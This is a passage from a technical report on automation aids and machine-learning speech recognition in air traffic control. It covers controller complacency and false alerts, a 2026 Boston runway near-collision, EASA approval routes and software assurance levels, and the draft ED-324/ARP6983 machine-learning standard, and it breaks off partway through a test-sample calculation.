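Controllers already use alerts that are wrong nearly as often as a tool with a 67% false alarm rate. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American en-route control were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was dangerously low. Around airports, the figures were 44% for conflict alerts and 61% for low-altitude warnings. The study based these estimates partly on whether controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance, and the true figures may be lower.

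Controllers may stop responding to a tool's alerts if they are often wrong, or stop looking for trouble that the tool hasn't flagged if its alerts are usually right.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system too seldom because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, without enough checking. The two overlap, but complacency mainly concerns where people look, and automation bias concerns what they decide.

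Suppose a controller using the Vienna tool says "flight level one one zero" but the label shows 120. A controller who trusts the tool and doesn't check the label before the ten seconds run out is complacent. One who sees 120 and concludes "I must have said 120" shows automation bias.

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. A controller makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, for instance when conflict detection does not report two converging flights and the controller doesn't spot them. A controller makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong output, for instance by turning an aircraft away from a conflict that does not exist, or by clearing the wrong flight to descend because the software highlighted it.

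The missed warning at Haneda fits neither definition, because the machine gave a prompt. Researchers call it disuse when people stop relying on a system, as the controllers there had.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A busy control position fits that description. Experts are as susceptible to complacency as beginners, and practice alone does not eliminate it.

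### A conflict detection aid that failed

The best-known experiment on this problem with working controllers is Metzger and Parasuraman's *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). It tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own routes and share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. The controllers worked both with and without an aid that pointed out pairs of aircraft that were going to come too close.

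In the first experiment, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with a reliable aid. In the second, the aid was imperfect, and controllers were worse at detecting one particular conflict with it than without it, so the aid's failure did more than remove its benefit.

Eye-movement recordings suggest why they did worse. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than without it. The information they needed was on the screen in both conditions.

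This result doesn't mean that controllers would be better off without such an aid. That depends on how often it fails:

*highest tolerable failure rate = (detection with a working aid − detection without an aid) ÷ (detection with a working aid − detection when the aid fails)*

Suppose, using invented figures, that controllers detect 90% of conflicts unaided, 99% of those an aid flags, and 60% of those it misses. The aid then reduces missed conflicts overall as long as it misses fewer than 23% of all conflicts. If controllers relied on it so completely that they found none of the conflicts it missed, that limit would fall to 9%.

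The experiment doesn't give reliable values for this formula, because its finding about failure comes from a single conflict. The finding is good evidence that an aid can make controllers worse at finding what it misses, but weak evidence of how much worse they would be in everyday work.

### 497 alerts from real traffic

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied whether controllers who receive too many false alerts ignore true ones, known as the "cry wolf" effect. They examined radar tracks from before and after 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or height, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

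About 234 of these alerts (47%) were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or slow responses to the true ones, as they should have if controllers had learned to ignore the system. They also did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared, so they must have seen the conflict coming on their own.

This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only five facilities. If each counts as one data point, a correlation would have to be about 0.88 or stronger to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a moderate cry-wolf effect could easily have gone undetected. The facilities probably also differed in traffic and staffing, which could hide a real effect or create a false one.

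An FAA report, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, and that many of those alerts were very brief. Radar tracks can't show whether a controller ignored an alert or considered it and rightly did nothing, so a low response rate is poor evidence of carelessness.

Controllers might not cope as well if nearly every alert were false. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from West African upper airspace and classed 313 as false. That left two real alerts in 11 months for all the controllers on duty. The paper reports that these controllers had other tools for anticipating conflicts, including monitors for cleared levels and routes. It warns that if false conflict alerts use the same sound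 as other alarms, controllers may come to disregard those alarms too.

### Why controllers coped in one study and not in the other

| | Metzger and Parasuraman | Wickens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Simulated, on routes chosen by pilots | Real, mostly on routes and levels that controllers had cleared |
| The tool's job | To find conflicts for the controller | To give a last warning if the controller has not resolved a conflict |
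| Type of failure | A conflict the aid did not report | Alerts without a real conflict |
| Result | Controllers detected the conflict less well than without the aid | No sign that false alerts led controllers to neglect true ones |

The two results are compatible because false alarms and misses affect people at different moments. False alarms make people less ready to act when an alert sounds (compliance), while misses make them trust the system less when it is silent (reliance). A person who knows that an alarm misses things will keep checking, which leaves less attention for other work.

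That correction happens only if the person learns of the misses. A false alarm is usually obvious within seconds, so a controller who gets several a day soon knows how far to trust the system. A miss may go unnoticed unless something goes wrong. If an aid misses one conflict in 100 and a controller has five conflicts in a shift, the aid will catch every conflict for about 20 shifts at a time, and each shift without a miss gives the controller another reason to check less.

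How well controllers can judge an alert also depends on what they know independently of it. Conflict alerts come late, when en-route controllers are expected to have already separated the traffic themselves. They know which clearances they have given, so they can judge many alerts at a glance. The controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study also had a radar display, but they could not rely on having planned the flight paths themselves, and the aid did part of the search for conflicts.

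In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tracked controllers' eye movements to help explain why aircraft had come too close in Swedish airspace in 2011 and 2012, even though the conflict detection tool was working properly. They suggest that the more time controllers spend examining the tool's possible conflicts, the less they have to look for conflicts themselves. They describe the problem as far from resolved.

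### The Boston near-collision of June 2026

A warning can also affect someone who never receives it. On 20 June 2026, a Delta Airbus A319 was about to land on runway 33L at Boston's Logan airport when an American Airlines Boeing 737 began its takeoff on runway 27, which crosses 33L. The aircraft, carrying 318 people in total, came within about 670 feet of each other. The times below come from the NTSB's preliminary findings, as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2026), an independent archive of accident records.

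| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:33:43 | The controller clears the American flight for takeoff, and its crew acknowledges |
| 11:34:02 | The controller tells a small aircraft that has just landed on 33L to hurry off the runway |
| 11:34:06 | The American flight starts to move |
| 11:34:14 | It stops |
| 11:34:33 | The small aircraft turns onto a taxiway |
| 11:34:37 | The American flight starts to move again |
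| 11:34:45 | The Delta crew begins to report that it is breaking off its landing |
| 11:34:50 | The controller asks the American crew where they are going |

The American crew had stopped because of a takeoff configuration warning, which signals that the flaps or another setting may be wrong for takeoff. They cut the power, checked the flaps, trim, parking brake and speedbrake, decided that the warning was "likely erroneous", and started again. CNN's *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* reports the false alarm as fact, but so far it is only the crew's conclusion. Investigators are still analysing the flight data, and newer audio has overwritten the cockpit voice recordings.

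The controller thought he saw the American flight begin its takeoff and heard nothing more from its crew, so he assumed it would continue and turned his attention to the small aircraft. When an alarm sounded in the tower, he looked out and was confused, because the small aircraft was already leaving the runway. He normally tilted a flight's paper strip after clearing it for takeoff. The American strip was not tilted, so he believed he must not have cleared the flight.

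Neither of the airport's automated protections prevented the conflict. Two other people in the tower recalled that the alarm sounded only after the Delta crew had started to break off the landing. Red lights on runway 27, which warn pilots not to take off, came on while the Delta flight was on final approach, but both American pilots said they didn't see any lit. The Delta captain averted the danger by watching the other aircraft and ordering the go-around.

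The crew checked the warning against the aircraft's actual settings, which is the opposite of automation bias. The controller's mistake did not come from trusting a machine either. If the warning was false, its main harm was a delay of about half a minute, during which the controller's knowledge of the runway went out of date. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

A readback detector would not have flagged anything, because the crew acknowledged a real clearance. A speech tool that updated an electronic strip could have prevented the controller's confusion about whether he had given it. But seeing "cleared for takeoff" on the screen might also have strengthened his belief that the aircraft had gone. Software that compared the clearance with radar could have warned him that the aircraft was still on the runway, though it would also issue warnings when crews were merely slow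 to start.

### Remedies tested in experiments

One remedy is to raise the threshold for an alert. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation in which controllers used a conflict alert with a shorter look-ahead. The shorter look-ahead should reduce nuisance alerts because aircraft have more time to turn or level off before the alert would sound, but it also leaves the controller less time to respond to a real conflict. The FAA had long wanted fewer nuisance alerts but had no hard data to base a timing change on.

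Alerts can also show how confident the machine is. Colcombe's dissertation on cockpit displays of nearby traffic compared ordinary two-stage alerts with three-stage ones that gave more information about the likelihood of a conflict. The extra stage did not make up for the effects of more false alarms. A recogniser that marked doubtful values in a label might do better, since the marks could draw the eye without interrupting, but it would not mark errors it was confident about.

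Studies of these cockpit displays have also produced conflicting results on how false alarms affect other tasks. In Colcombe's experiments, higher false alarm rates worsened people's performance on a second task. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that as false alerts increased, student pilots complied less but did better on the flying task they were performing at the same time. Perhaps an alarm disrupts other work until people learn to ignore it, in which case the improvement came with a loss of safety.

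Software could also watch for signs that a controller has missed a warning. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) found that different failures to detect warnings produced distinct eye movements. Its model sorted controllers' responses into four types with 80% precision. The study also found that continuous warnings made controllers less aware of the warnings but better at anticipating what would happen next. A steady signal such as Haneda's yellow runway may therefore be a poor way to get attention, even if it helps controllers who have already noticed it.

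Explanations might help controllers decide when to trust a tool. In *Strategic Conformance*, a thesis on automated advice in air traffic control, Westin (2017) argues that people may reject good advice if its reasoning is hidden or differs from their own. A useful explanation for a readback alert would be short, showing the level the controller gave and the level the pilot repeated, perhaps with a button to replay both. The recording matters because the displayed text comes from the speech recogniser, which may have caused a false alert.

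### When the person checking is also the speaker

Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers had to find a conflict that nobody had mentioned. A controller who checks a label filled in from their own speech has an advantage, because they already know what the entry should be. But they have to remember one clearance among dozens, and the memory fades as the next pilot calls. They may also see the number they expect instead of the one on the screen, just as writers overlook their own typing errors.

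A wrong entry appears in the same purple as a correct one, and the aircraft still does what the controller said, so the controller gets no feedback that would prompt more careful checking. Controllers handled false conflict alerts calmly in the study by Wickens and colleagues, but that therefore offers little reassurance about label filling. The unreported conflict in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment is a closer parallel, and it is consistent with the Vienna result that controllers left about half of the tool's failures uncorrected.

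A second controller would provide a more independent check, but not a complete one. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals.

A readback detector's false alerts may lead controllers to dismiss real ones. These alerts are harder to judge than conflict alerts because the speech is already over, whereas the aircraft in a conflict alert are still on the radar. When the detector is silent, controllers may listen less carefully. The older American figures on how many readback errors controllers notice, combined with the 82% detection rate from Iceland, give a rough idea of how many errors could be missed as a result.

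| Readback errors missed, per 100 | No detector | Detector, controllers listen as before | Detector, controllers stop listening for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Tower | 37 | 7 | 18 |
| Approach | 50 | 9 | 18 |

The calculation assumes that controllers act on every correct alert and that the errors the detector misses are no harder for people to hear than the ones it catches. Both assumptions are optimistic. Controllers will ignore some correct alerts if most alerts are false, and a noisy transmission can make both the software and the listener miss an error.

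In towers and approach control, the detector would reduce missed errors even if controllers relied on it completely, but in en route control, complete reliance would nearly double them. To keep missed errors from rising en route, controllers would still have to catch at least eight of the 18 errors that the detector missed (44%).

A trial that counted only correct and false alerts could not show whether controllers who rely on a detector catch fewer errors themselves. It would also need to include readback errors that the detector misses, and compare how many of these the controllers catch with and without it. At a realistic rate of 20 errors per 1,000 exchanges, a detector that found 82% would miss about one every 280 exchanges, or one in nearly three hours of work at 100 exchanges an hour. Researchers could make the misses more frequent to save time, but controllers who met one every few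 minutes would soon stop assuming that a readback was correct because the detector had not flagged it.

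## Europe's existing approval rules for air traffic software

European law mostly lets the organisation that runs the control centre choose what evidence to provide, including whether to run a trial. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 makes this organisation, the service provider, responsible for showing that a change to its service is safe. Regulations (EU) 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 add checks on the equipment and the companies that make it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes guidance on all three regulations and issues some of the approvals itself. None of the three regulations has provisions written for machine learning, although the European Union's proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation would amend them all, according to EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*.

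### The provider's own assessment

A provider that wanted to install the label-filling tool from the Vienna trial would assess the change and notify its national authority, which would then decide whether to review the assessment. Regulation 2017/373 requires a review if the likelihood that the safety argument is complex or unfamiliar to the provider, combined with the severity of the possible consequences, is significant. If the authority reviews the change, the provider has to wait for approval. Otherwise, it can go ahead on its own assessment.

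Most providers are unfamiliar with trained recognisers. But a provider that adopted the severity rating from the 2023 safety assessment would report the lowest class, "no immediate effect on safety". An authority that accepted this rating could reasonably decide not to review the change. If the rating were too optimistic, the provider would need less evidence and an outsider would be less likely to notice the mistake.

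In SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), British and Spanish regulators considered a machine-learning tool that forecasts traffic complexity for en-route control. They found that national authorities had no dedicated certification path for such an advisory tool, and that the provider would have to validate and approve it under its own safety management system. The tool had no way to detect whether its forecasts were getting worse over time.

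### Certificate, declaration or statement

Regulation 2023/1768 sorts equipment into three groups by how directly it affects aircraft separation. The table follows the consolidated text in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for ATM/ANS* (2024).

| Route | Equipment | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Controller–pilot communications, and air traffic control equipment that enables separation or prevents collisions | EASA |
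| Declaration of design compliance | Communications between ground stations, navigation and surveillance | The manufacturer, which needs EASA's approval as an organisation |
| Statement of compliance | Other equipment, such as weather and traffic flow systems | The service provider, or an approved manufacturer at its request |

A manufacturer could argue that label filling needs only a statement of compliance, because the tool saves typing and controllers can go back to the mouse if it stops working. *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (Garcia-Chico, 2025) presents proposed EASA guidance under which arrival managers would need only such a statement, because they help controllers order traffic efficiently.

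The argument for a certificate is stronger, because the same proposal requires one for flight data processing, monitoring aids and safety nets, which are last-minute warnings such as conflict alerts. A speech tool that writes levels and headings into the flight data changes the information these systems use. Another criterion in the proposal is whether a failure or malfunction would immediately degrade the service. A recogniser that stops producing output might not degrade it immediately, but one that enters a wrong level immediately makes conflict detection less reliable.

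If a product has functions that belong on different routes, the strictest route applies. But manufacturers decide what a product includes. A recogniser sold as part of a flight data system would need a certificate, like the rest of the system. The maker of a separate recogniser that only sends proposed values to another company's certified system might claim that a statement is enough.

A manufacturer may also add functions that the certificate does not cover, as long as it shows that they don't interfere with the certified ones. A button that replays the last transmission could meet that condition, but it is hard to see how a tool whose purpose is to write into the certified system's data could.

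According to EASA's question-and-answer list *Air Traffic Management / Air Navigation Services (ATM/ANS) ground equipment*, a tool's intended function determines its approval route. One questioner called the category of electronic flight strips debatable, and EASA replied that later guidance would illustrate the scope. Flight strips hold much the same clearances as a radar label, so a tool that fills in labels probably needs a certificate, but no published decision settles the matter. The case of a readback detector is clearer. It writes nothing into the flight data, but it resembles a monitoring aid because its purpose is to catch errors that could bring aircraft too close together.

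To obtain a certificate, a company must first hold an EASA design approval under Regulation 2023/1769. It then submits a programme describing the design, its intended use, its limits and the evidence it proposes to provide. EASA decides how closely to examine that evidence, taking into account the novelty and complexity of the design, the harm it could do and the company's experience. If novel features make the existing specifications inadequate, EASA must add special conditions. A trained recogniser would very likely need them.

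EASA is already approving companies. ERA (2026), which makes surveillance equipment, announced in June that its Slovak subsidiary had received an approval covering selected air traffic control applications. A speech recognition company without its own approval could supply its software to an approved manufacturer.

For now, though, the choice of route makes little practical difference. Until 12 September 2028, providers can put equipment that needs a certificate into operation with a statement of compliance instead. From the following day, that equipment counts as certified unless EASA finds that it falls short, and EASA has until 12 September 2030 to evaluate it. A label-filling tool introduced in 2027 could therefore handle real traffic for about three years before EASA evaluated it, although the national authority would oversee the provider's statement.

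That statement has to show that the equipment meets EASA's *Detailed Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance & Guidance Material for certification* (2023). These have sections on flight data processing and voice communications but none on speech recognition, so only the general requirements would apply to it. One of these is that developers match the software's assurance level to how severe a failure would be. EUROCAE (2026), which writes European aviation equipment standards, has identified software development, flight data processing and safety nets as areas that may need new standards.

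### From severity to an assurance level

EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019) explains how a provider chooses the software assurance level. The provider starts with the worst credible effect of a software failure, then considers how likely that effect is and what defences the system's design and procedures include. If the provider cannot show that software parts are independent of one another, they all take the level of the most critical part.

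Under the guidance, parts are independent if the same failure does not make them inoperative. That definition works well for two programs on one server, which may crash together, but less well for a speech tool. If the tool passes a wrong flight level to a conflict detector, the detector keeps running but produces wrong predictions. A provider could therefore call the two programs independent even though the detector depends on the tool's output.

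The provider can then follow an industry standard. EASA lists several, including ED-153 and ED-109A, whose American edition is DO-278A. ED-109A has six levels, from AL1, the strictest, to AL6, which has no development or test objectives. ED-153 has four levels and also covers buying, operating and maintaining the software. EASA advises against mixing provisions from different standards, because each standards group has checked only its own provisions for consistency.

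At AL3, a developer has to do the following:

- Write requirements for what the software must do, and break them down into detailed requirements from which a programmer can write code.
- Trace each detailed requirement up to its source and down to the code, so that reviewers can find missing functions and code that nobody asked for.
- Review the requirements, design and code, checking each against the stage before it.
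- Test every requirement with both normal and abnormal inputs.
- Measure which statements in the code ran during the tests, and account for any that did not.

For the Vienna display's ten-second timer, one requirement might be that the software accepts a proposed value after ten seconds unless the controller rejects it. The programmer turns this into a line of code that accepts the value once ten seconds have passed without a rejection. A reviewer can compare the code with the requirement. Testers then check what happens at nine seconds, at eleven seconds, and when the controller clicks reject just before the deadline.

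The measurement in the last step is called code coverage, and it becomes stricter at higher levels. At AL3, a single test in which the software accepts the value is enough to cover that line. AL2 also requires a test in which the condition is false. AL1 requires tests showing that each half of the condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests in all. Coverage can reveal a branch that the tests never reached, but it does not prove that the code is right.

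The amount of work therefore depends heavily on the severity rating. If a provider mapped "no immediate effect on safety" directly onto ED-109A's scale, the tool would be AL6, and the developer would not have to take any of these steps.

### Where a trained model breaks the chain

A joint working group of EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International examined whether existing standards suit machine learning. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is known as AIR6988, or ER-022 in Europe. It compares those standards with a typical machine-learning development process and outlines what a new standard would need. The same group produced the draft industry standard for machine learning, ED-324 / ARP6983.

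A developer can require a speech recogniser to get fewer than 2.5% of commands wrong, but cannot break this down into detailed requirements for the model's millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers together, and no single one makes the model recognise "eight". The training recordings therefore specify much of what written requirements would specify for ordinary software. Having too few recordings of an accent or callsign is like missing a requirement, but a reviewer would not find the gap by reading the written requirements.

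EASA's guidance is more flexible on this point than the industry standards. It lets a provider trace a requirement to whatever design level tests show the software meets it at, which could be the whole model. But it requires evidence that the software contains no functions that adversely affect safety. Reviewers can look for such functions in ordinary code but can only test for them in a trained model. The network in the HAAWAII project sometimes produced made-up commands for calls that should have been easy.

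Testers learn very little about such a model from code coverage. A neural network multiplies and adds the same way for every recording, so one recording of "good morning" may run nearly every statement in its code. Testers could reach 100% coverage without discovering that the model sometimes drops the word "eight", as the Vienna recogniser did.

Stricter coverage doesn't help much either. Many networks contain units that switch on or off depending on the input, and testers could test each one in both states. But 1,000 such units have about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations of on and off, and the error may appear in only a few of them.

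Ordinary testing also relies on similar inputs producing similar results. If the timer works at eleven and at twenty seconds, a tester who has read the code can be confident that it works at fifteen. A recogniser may get a sentence right and then get it wrong when the same controller speaks a little faster or a fan is running, so developers have to rely on statistics. To show with 95% confidence that a recogniser gets fewer than one flight level in 1,000 wrong, they need about 3,000 representative examples without an error. They need another 3,000 for each accent, microphone or noise condition about which they want to make the same claim.

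Retraining raises the problem again. EASA's guidance requires the evidence to come from a known version of the software with known configuration data. When programmers change one line of ordinary code, they can usually work out which tests to repeat, but retraining may change every number in the model, so a model that improves on one waypoint name could get worse on another. Under a statement of compliance, new or modified software functions count as a major change and require a new statement. The rules do not make clear whether a retrained model that does the same job counts as modified.

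Much of a speech tool is ordinary software, including the display, the timer and any hand-written rules for extracting commands. A developer can put these parts through ED-109A in the usual way. How far the recogniser falls short of the standard depends on the assurance level. AL5 requires tests of the overall requirements but no detailed requirements or code coverage, so a recogniser could largely meet it. At AL3 and stricter levels, a recogniser cannot meet the objectives as written.

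### Ways round the gap

EASA's guidance already allows for software that cannot go through the normal process, such as off-the-shelf products. A provider that cannot gather enough evidence about the software itself should limit the effects of a failure, for example through the system's design or by monitoring the software in service. A provider could apply the same reasoning to a trained model.

The easiest option is to give the model a low assurance level. This assumes that a wrong label almost never contributes to a serious event, but nobody has measured how often it does. The argument is also circular if, as in the 2023 workshop, it relies on alerts that use the same flight data.

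EASA advises providers to compare the effects of reported software failures with the severity they had assumed, so that they can correct a rating that turns out to be too low. However, the reports would not include label-filling errors that controllers did not notice.

Another option is to put a conventionally developed check behind the model. The check could reject a callsign not on the frequency or an instruction to descend to a level above the aircraft. Developers could trace, review and test it under ED-109A at a high assurance level while leaving the recogniser at a lower one. EASA's specifications also require them to verify that such monitoring detects the failure it is meant to catch.

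Simple rules would not detect a wrong but plausible level. A better check would compare the level in the label with the one selected on the aircraft's autopilot and keep the label's value provisional until the two match. The check must not share the recogniser's weaknesses. The autopilot setting is independent of the recogniser, but a check against the pilot's readback would be less independent if the same model transcribed it, and a callsign check would fail if both programs used the same faulty list. The autopilot comparison covers only levels, and it would not catch a controller's slip of the tongue.

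Developers could measure how well such a check works. Suppose, very pessimistically, that every wrong entry that both the controller and the check missed caused a significant incident. On the earlier estimate for Vienna, the check could then miss no more than one in 600 of the wrong entries that the controller missed. To show this with 95% confidence, the check would have to catch about 1,800 recognition errors in a row. At 11 errors an hour, a simulator would produce that many in about 165 hours, nearly twelve times the length of the Vienna runs with the tool. That is expensive but feasible, unlike observing accident rates directly.

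The remaining option is to remove the ten-second timer and require a controller to confirm every entry. This would catch errors only if the controller reads the value before clicking. With a command error rate of 2.4%, about 41 of every 42 entries would be correct, and a busy controller could easily start clicking without reading. A more accurate recogniser would make this worse. The Vienna trial did not test compulsory confirmation, so it gives no estimate of how many errors controllers would catch this way.

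Confirmation would also use up some of the time the tool saves. If every label command in the Vienna trial had needed its own one-second click, controllers would have spent about 13% of their time confirming entries, compared with a quarter entering them by mouse. The figure would be lower where controllers gave a flight several commands together, since one click could accept several values.

A provider that justifies a low assurance level by assuming controllers will notice wrong values cannot also present their confirmation as an additional safeguard. SafeTeam's regulators raised a related concern about liability, which currently falls on the controller who makes the decision. Nobody has defined how the developer and the provider would share it if a digital assistant contributed to an incident.

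The most promising design is probably one in which the software accepts a level once the aircraft reports the same setting, but asks the controller to click to confirm headings, speeds and other values that it cannot check independently. Controllers would have fewer entries to confirm and might read them more carefully. The provider could test this by inserting wrong values into a simulation and counting how many reach the flight data, and could repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model.

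## The draft industry standard for machine learning, ED-324 / ARP6983

Existing software standards leave a gap between a recogniser's written requirements and the millions of numbers set during training. ED-324, whose American edition is ARP6983, should fill it. Developers would show that they chose and checked their data properly, and that the trained model performs well enough both on its own and in the finished system. This evidence, called learning assurance, would replace tracing each requirement to a line of code. The joint group that reported on the gap in 2021, EUROCAE WG-114 / SAE International G-34, is writing the standard. Its members come from industry, universities and aviation authorities.

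### Timetable and scope

The group is well behind schedule. In mid-2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date of the first public version. EUROCAE later aimed for the end of 2025. In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, gave a new date of June 2026. The group was then working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot, and EUROCAE had just invited outsiders to comment until mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The group's page on EUROCAE's website, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. The group next meets on 7 December.

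The standard will matter more once authorities accept it as a way to comply with their rules. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for neural networks, predicts that EASA will do so. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, say that EASA has set conditions for accepting the standard. One is that it must continue to cover air traffic equipment as well as aircraft.

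The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. That includes a speech recogniser trained on transcribed recordings, but probably not the language models in the newest readback detectors, which learned mostly from unlabelled text. A second issue should add other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

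Developers can use the draft only up to assurance level AL3. If an assessor put a speech tool at AL2 or AL1, its developers would have no agreed process for the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA will not lower a model's level just because the model is part of a larger system. That could rule out the cheaper design, which pairs a low-level recogniser with a high-level conventional check, unless the provider can show that the check stops the recogniser's errors.

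The draft leaves out information security and human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in separate reports. Leaving out human factors matters more for label filling, because the standard will not cover whether controllers notice wrong values.

### Why the process is a W

Engineers usually draw software development as a V. The left side runs down from the system's requirements through the design to the code. The right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts, with each part tested against the requirements at the same level of the V.

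Developing a trained model takes two passes through the V, which together form a W. Developers first go down from the model's requirements through data collection to training, and come back up by testing the trained model. The model then works on the computers that trained it, but it is not yet a product. Developers go down again to convert it into software for the control centre, and up again to test that software in the whole system. The test of the trained model, at the middle peak of the W, lets developers tell whether a later error came from the learning or from the conversion.

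The process applies to what the draft calls a machine learning constituent, meaning one or more models plus the data processing they need. For a speech tool, the error rate a developer can claim can depend on what the constituent includes. The Vienna software made about eight times as many errors without its list of nearby callsigns. A developer who includes the list in the constituent can claim the lower error rate but must also show that the list is complete and up to date.

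### Requirements and the operational design domain

A requirement for a model normally allows some errors. If the limit is 2.5% of commands, a recogniser that gets 2% wrong counts as correct. The requirement therefore has to separate errors by their possible consequences, with a stricter limit for a wrong flight level than for a wrong radio frequency. It also has to state the conditions in which the limit applies.

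Those conditions are the operational design domain. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a report by NASA's certification researchers, describes it as a set of parameters with permitted values. The table shows part of an example description for a recogniser that processes speech from both controllers and pilots at an approach unit, next to the recordings its developer has. All the details are invented.

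| Condition | What the recogniser must handle | What the recordings contain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accents | Pilots from every airline in the timetable | Mostly local airlines, with three minutes from Gulf carriers | Too little speech to test Gulf carriers separately |
| Radio noise | Speech at least 10 decibels louder than the noise | Speech at least 15 decibels louder | Nothing near the limit |
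| Phraseology | Standard calls, local short forms and emergency calls | Eleven months of routine traffic | Two emergency descents |
| Waypoints and callsigns | Every name on the current chart and timetable | Traffic from before the last chart change | No examples of four new waypoints |
| Overlapping calls | None, so the tool must leave the label unchanged | No overlaps, because the transcribers skipped them | No way to test whether the tool stays silent |

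The last row shows how a sensible cleaning step can remove the examples needed to meet a requirement. The first row resembles the trouble the Spanish callsign recogniser had with Emirates pilots, which a table like this might have exposed before the trial.

A dataset can also lack particular combinations of conditions. A developer may have many recordings of Gulf pilots and many noisy calls, but none of Gulf pilots on a noisy frequency. Five accent groups, three noise levels and four kinds of phraseology already give 60 combinations. Agogino and colleagues distinguish ordinary inputs from edge and corner cases, which lie at the limits of the domain. Examples would be a call at the noise limit, or a fast speaker using a new callsign at that limit.

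Developers can close a gap by recording more speech, adding noise to clean recordings or generating speech with the new waypoint names. They can also narrow the domain, for example by excluding emergency calls. Narrowing the domain helps only if the tool can detect calls that fall outside it.

### Checking and dividing the data

The developer must next show that the recordings suit the domain. Agogino and colleagues want data to be relevant, accurate, complete and representative. In representative data, conditions occur in the same proportions as in real use. These aims can conflict. If 1% of calls contain a new waypoint, a representative training set may contain too few such calls to learn from. The developer can add more for training, but must then weight the test results by how often each kind of call occurs in real use.

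For speech, accuracy mostly means correct transcripts. If transcribers mistype one flight level in 200, even a perfect recogniser will appear to get 0.5% of levels wrong, and the developer can't use the test to support a claim of a 0.1% error rate. Someone has to listen again wherever the recogniser and the transcript disagree. Transcribers who start from a recogniser's draft may also leave its mistakes in place, which makes the recogniser look better than it is.

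So far, software helps little with these checks. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, a 2024 study by Airbus Protect and two French partners, tested tools that judge whether datasets are complete and representative. One of its test cases was transcribing air traffic control speech with several accents, including French and Chinese. The tools gave some useful results for tables of numbers and images, but not for speech that software had converted into numerical form. Developers therefore still depend on people who know the traffic to identify what is missing from the data.

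Developers then divide the recordings into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to choose between versions, and they don't use the test set until the end. If they shuffle individual calls among the sets, the same controllers' voices will be in all three, and the test will mostly measure how well the recogniser handles familiar voices. They should divide the recordings by speaker and by day, and keep any artificially noisy copy in the same set as its original.

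Developers need to take a similar precaution with new names. A developer could have predicted the Vienna recogniser's trouble with waypoints in northern Germany by leaving some Vienna waypoints out of the training set and testing it only on those.

Developers also need new recordings for the final test once they have changed the model to fix errors it made on the test set, because that set has then become validation data.

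### Training, conversion and the second round of tests

During training, developers try to avoid a model too simple to learn the task or so complex that it memorises its examples. A recogniser that has memorised last summer's callsigns will do well on old recordings but badly when the timetable changes. Developers also record which data, settings and software produced each version. If the recogniser keeps dropping the word "eight", an engineer can check whether the word is also missing from the training transcripts.

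The trained model must meet its requirements on the test set before developers convert it. Conversion may remove parts of the network that have little effect, or store its numbers less precisely so that it runs faster. The recogniser may also have to process speech as it arrives in the control room, whereas in development it could wait for the whole call. Any of these changes could cause it to transcribe an unclear "five" as "nine". Developers therefore run the same test set again and compare the two sets of output call by call, because the average error rate could stay the same even if errors shifted from one accent to another.

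Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that testing the converted software by itself cannot establish that the model has kept its performance, so developers have to test it in the system. For a speech tool, this means using the centre's own radios and live callsign list, including moments when the list is late or a controller starts talking before the transmitter is ready. This is also when to check that two overlapping calls do not change the label.

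### How many test commands support a claim

The figure of 3,000 error-free examples for a claim of one error in 1,000, at 95% confidence, comes from a short calculation. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of getting *n* independent flight levels right in a row would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 levels. In general:

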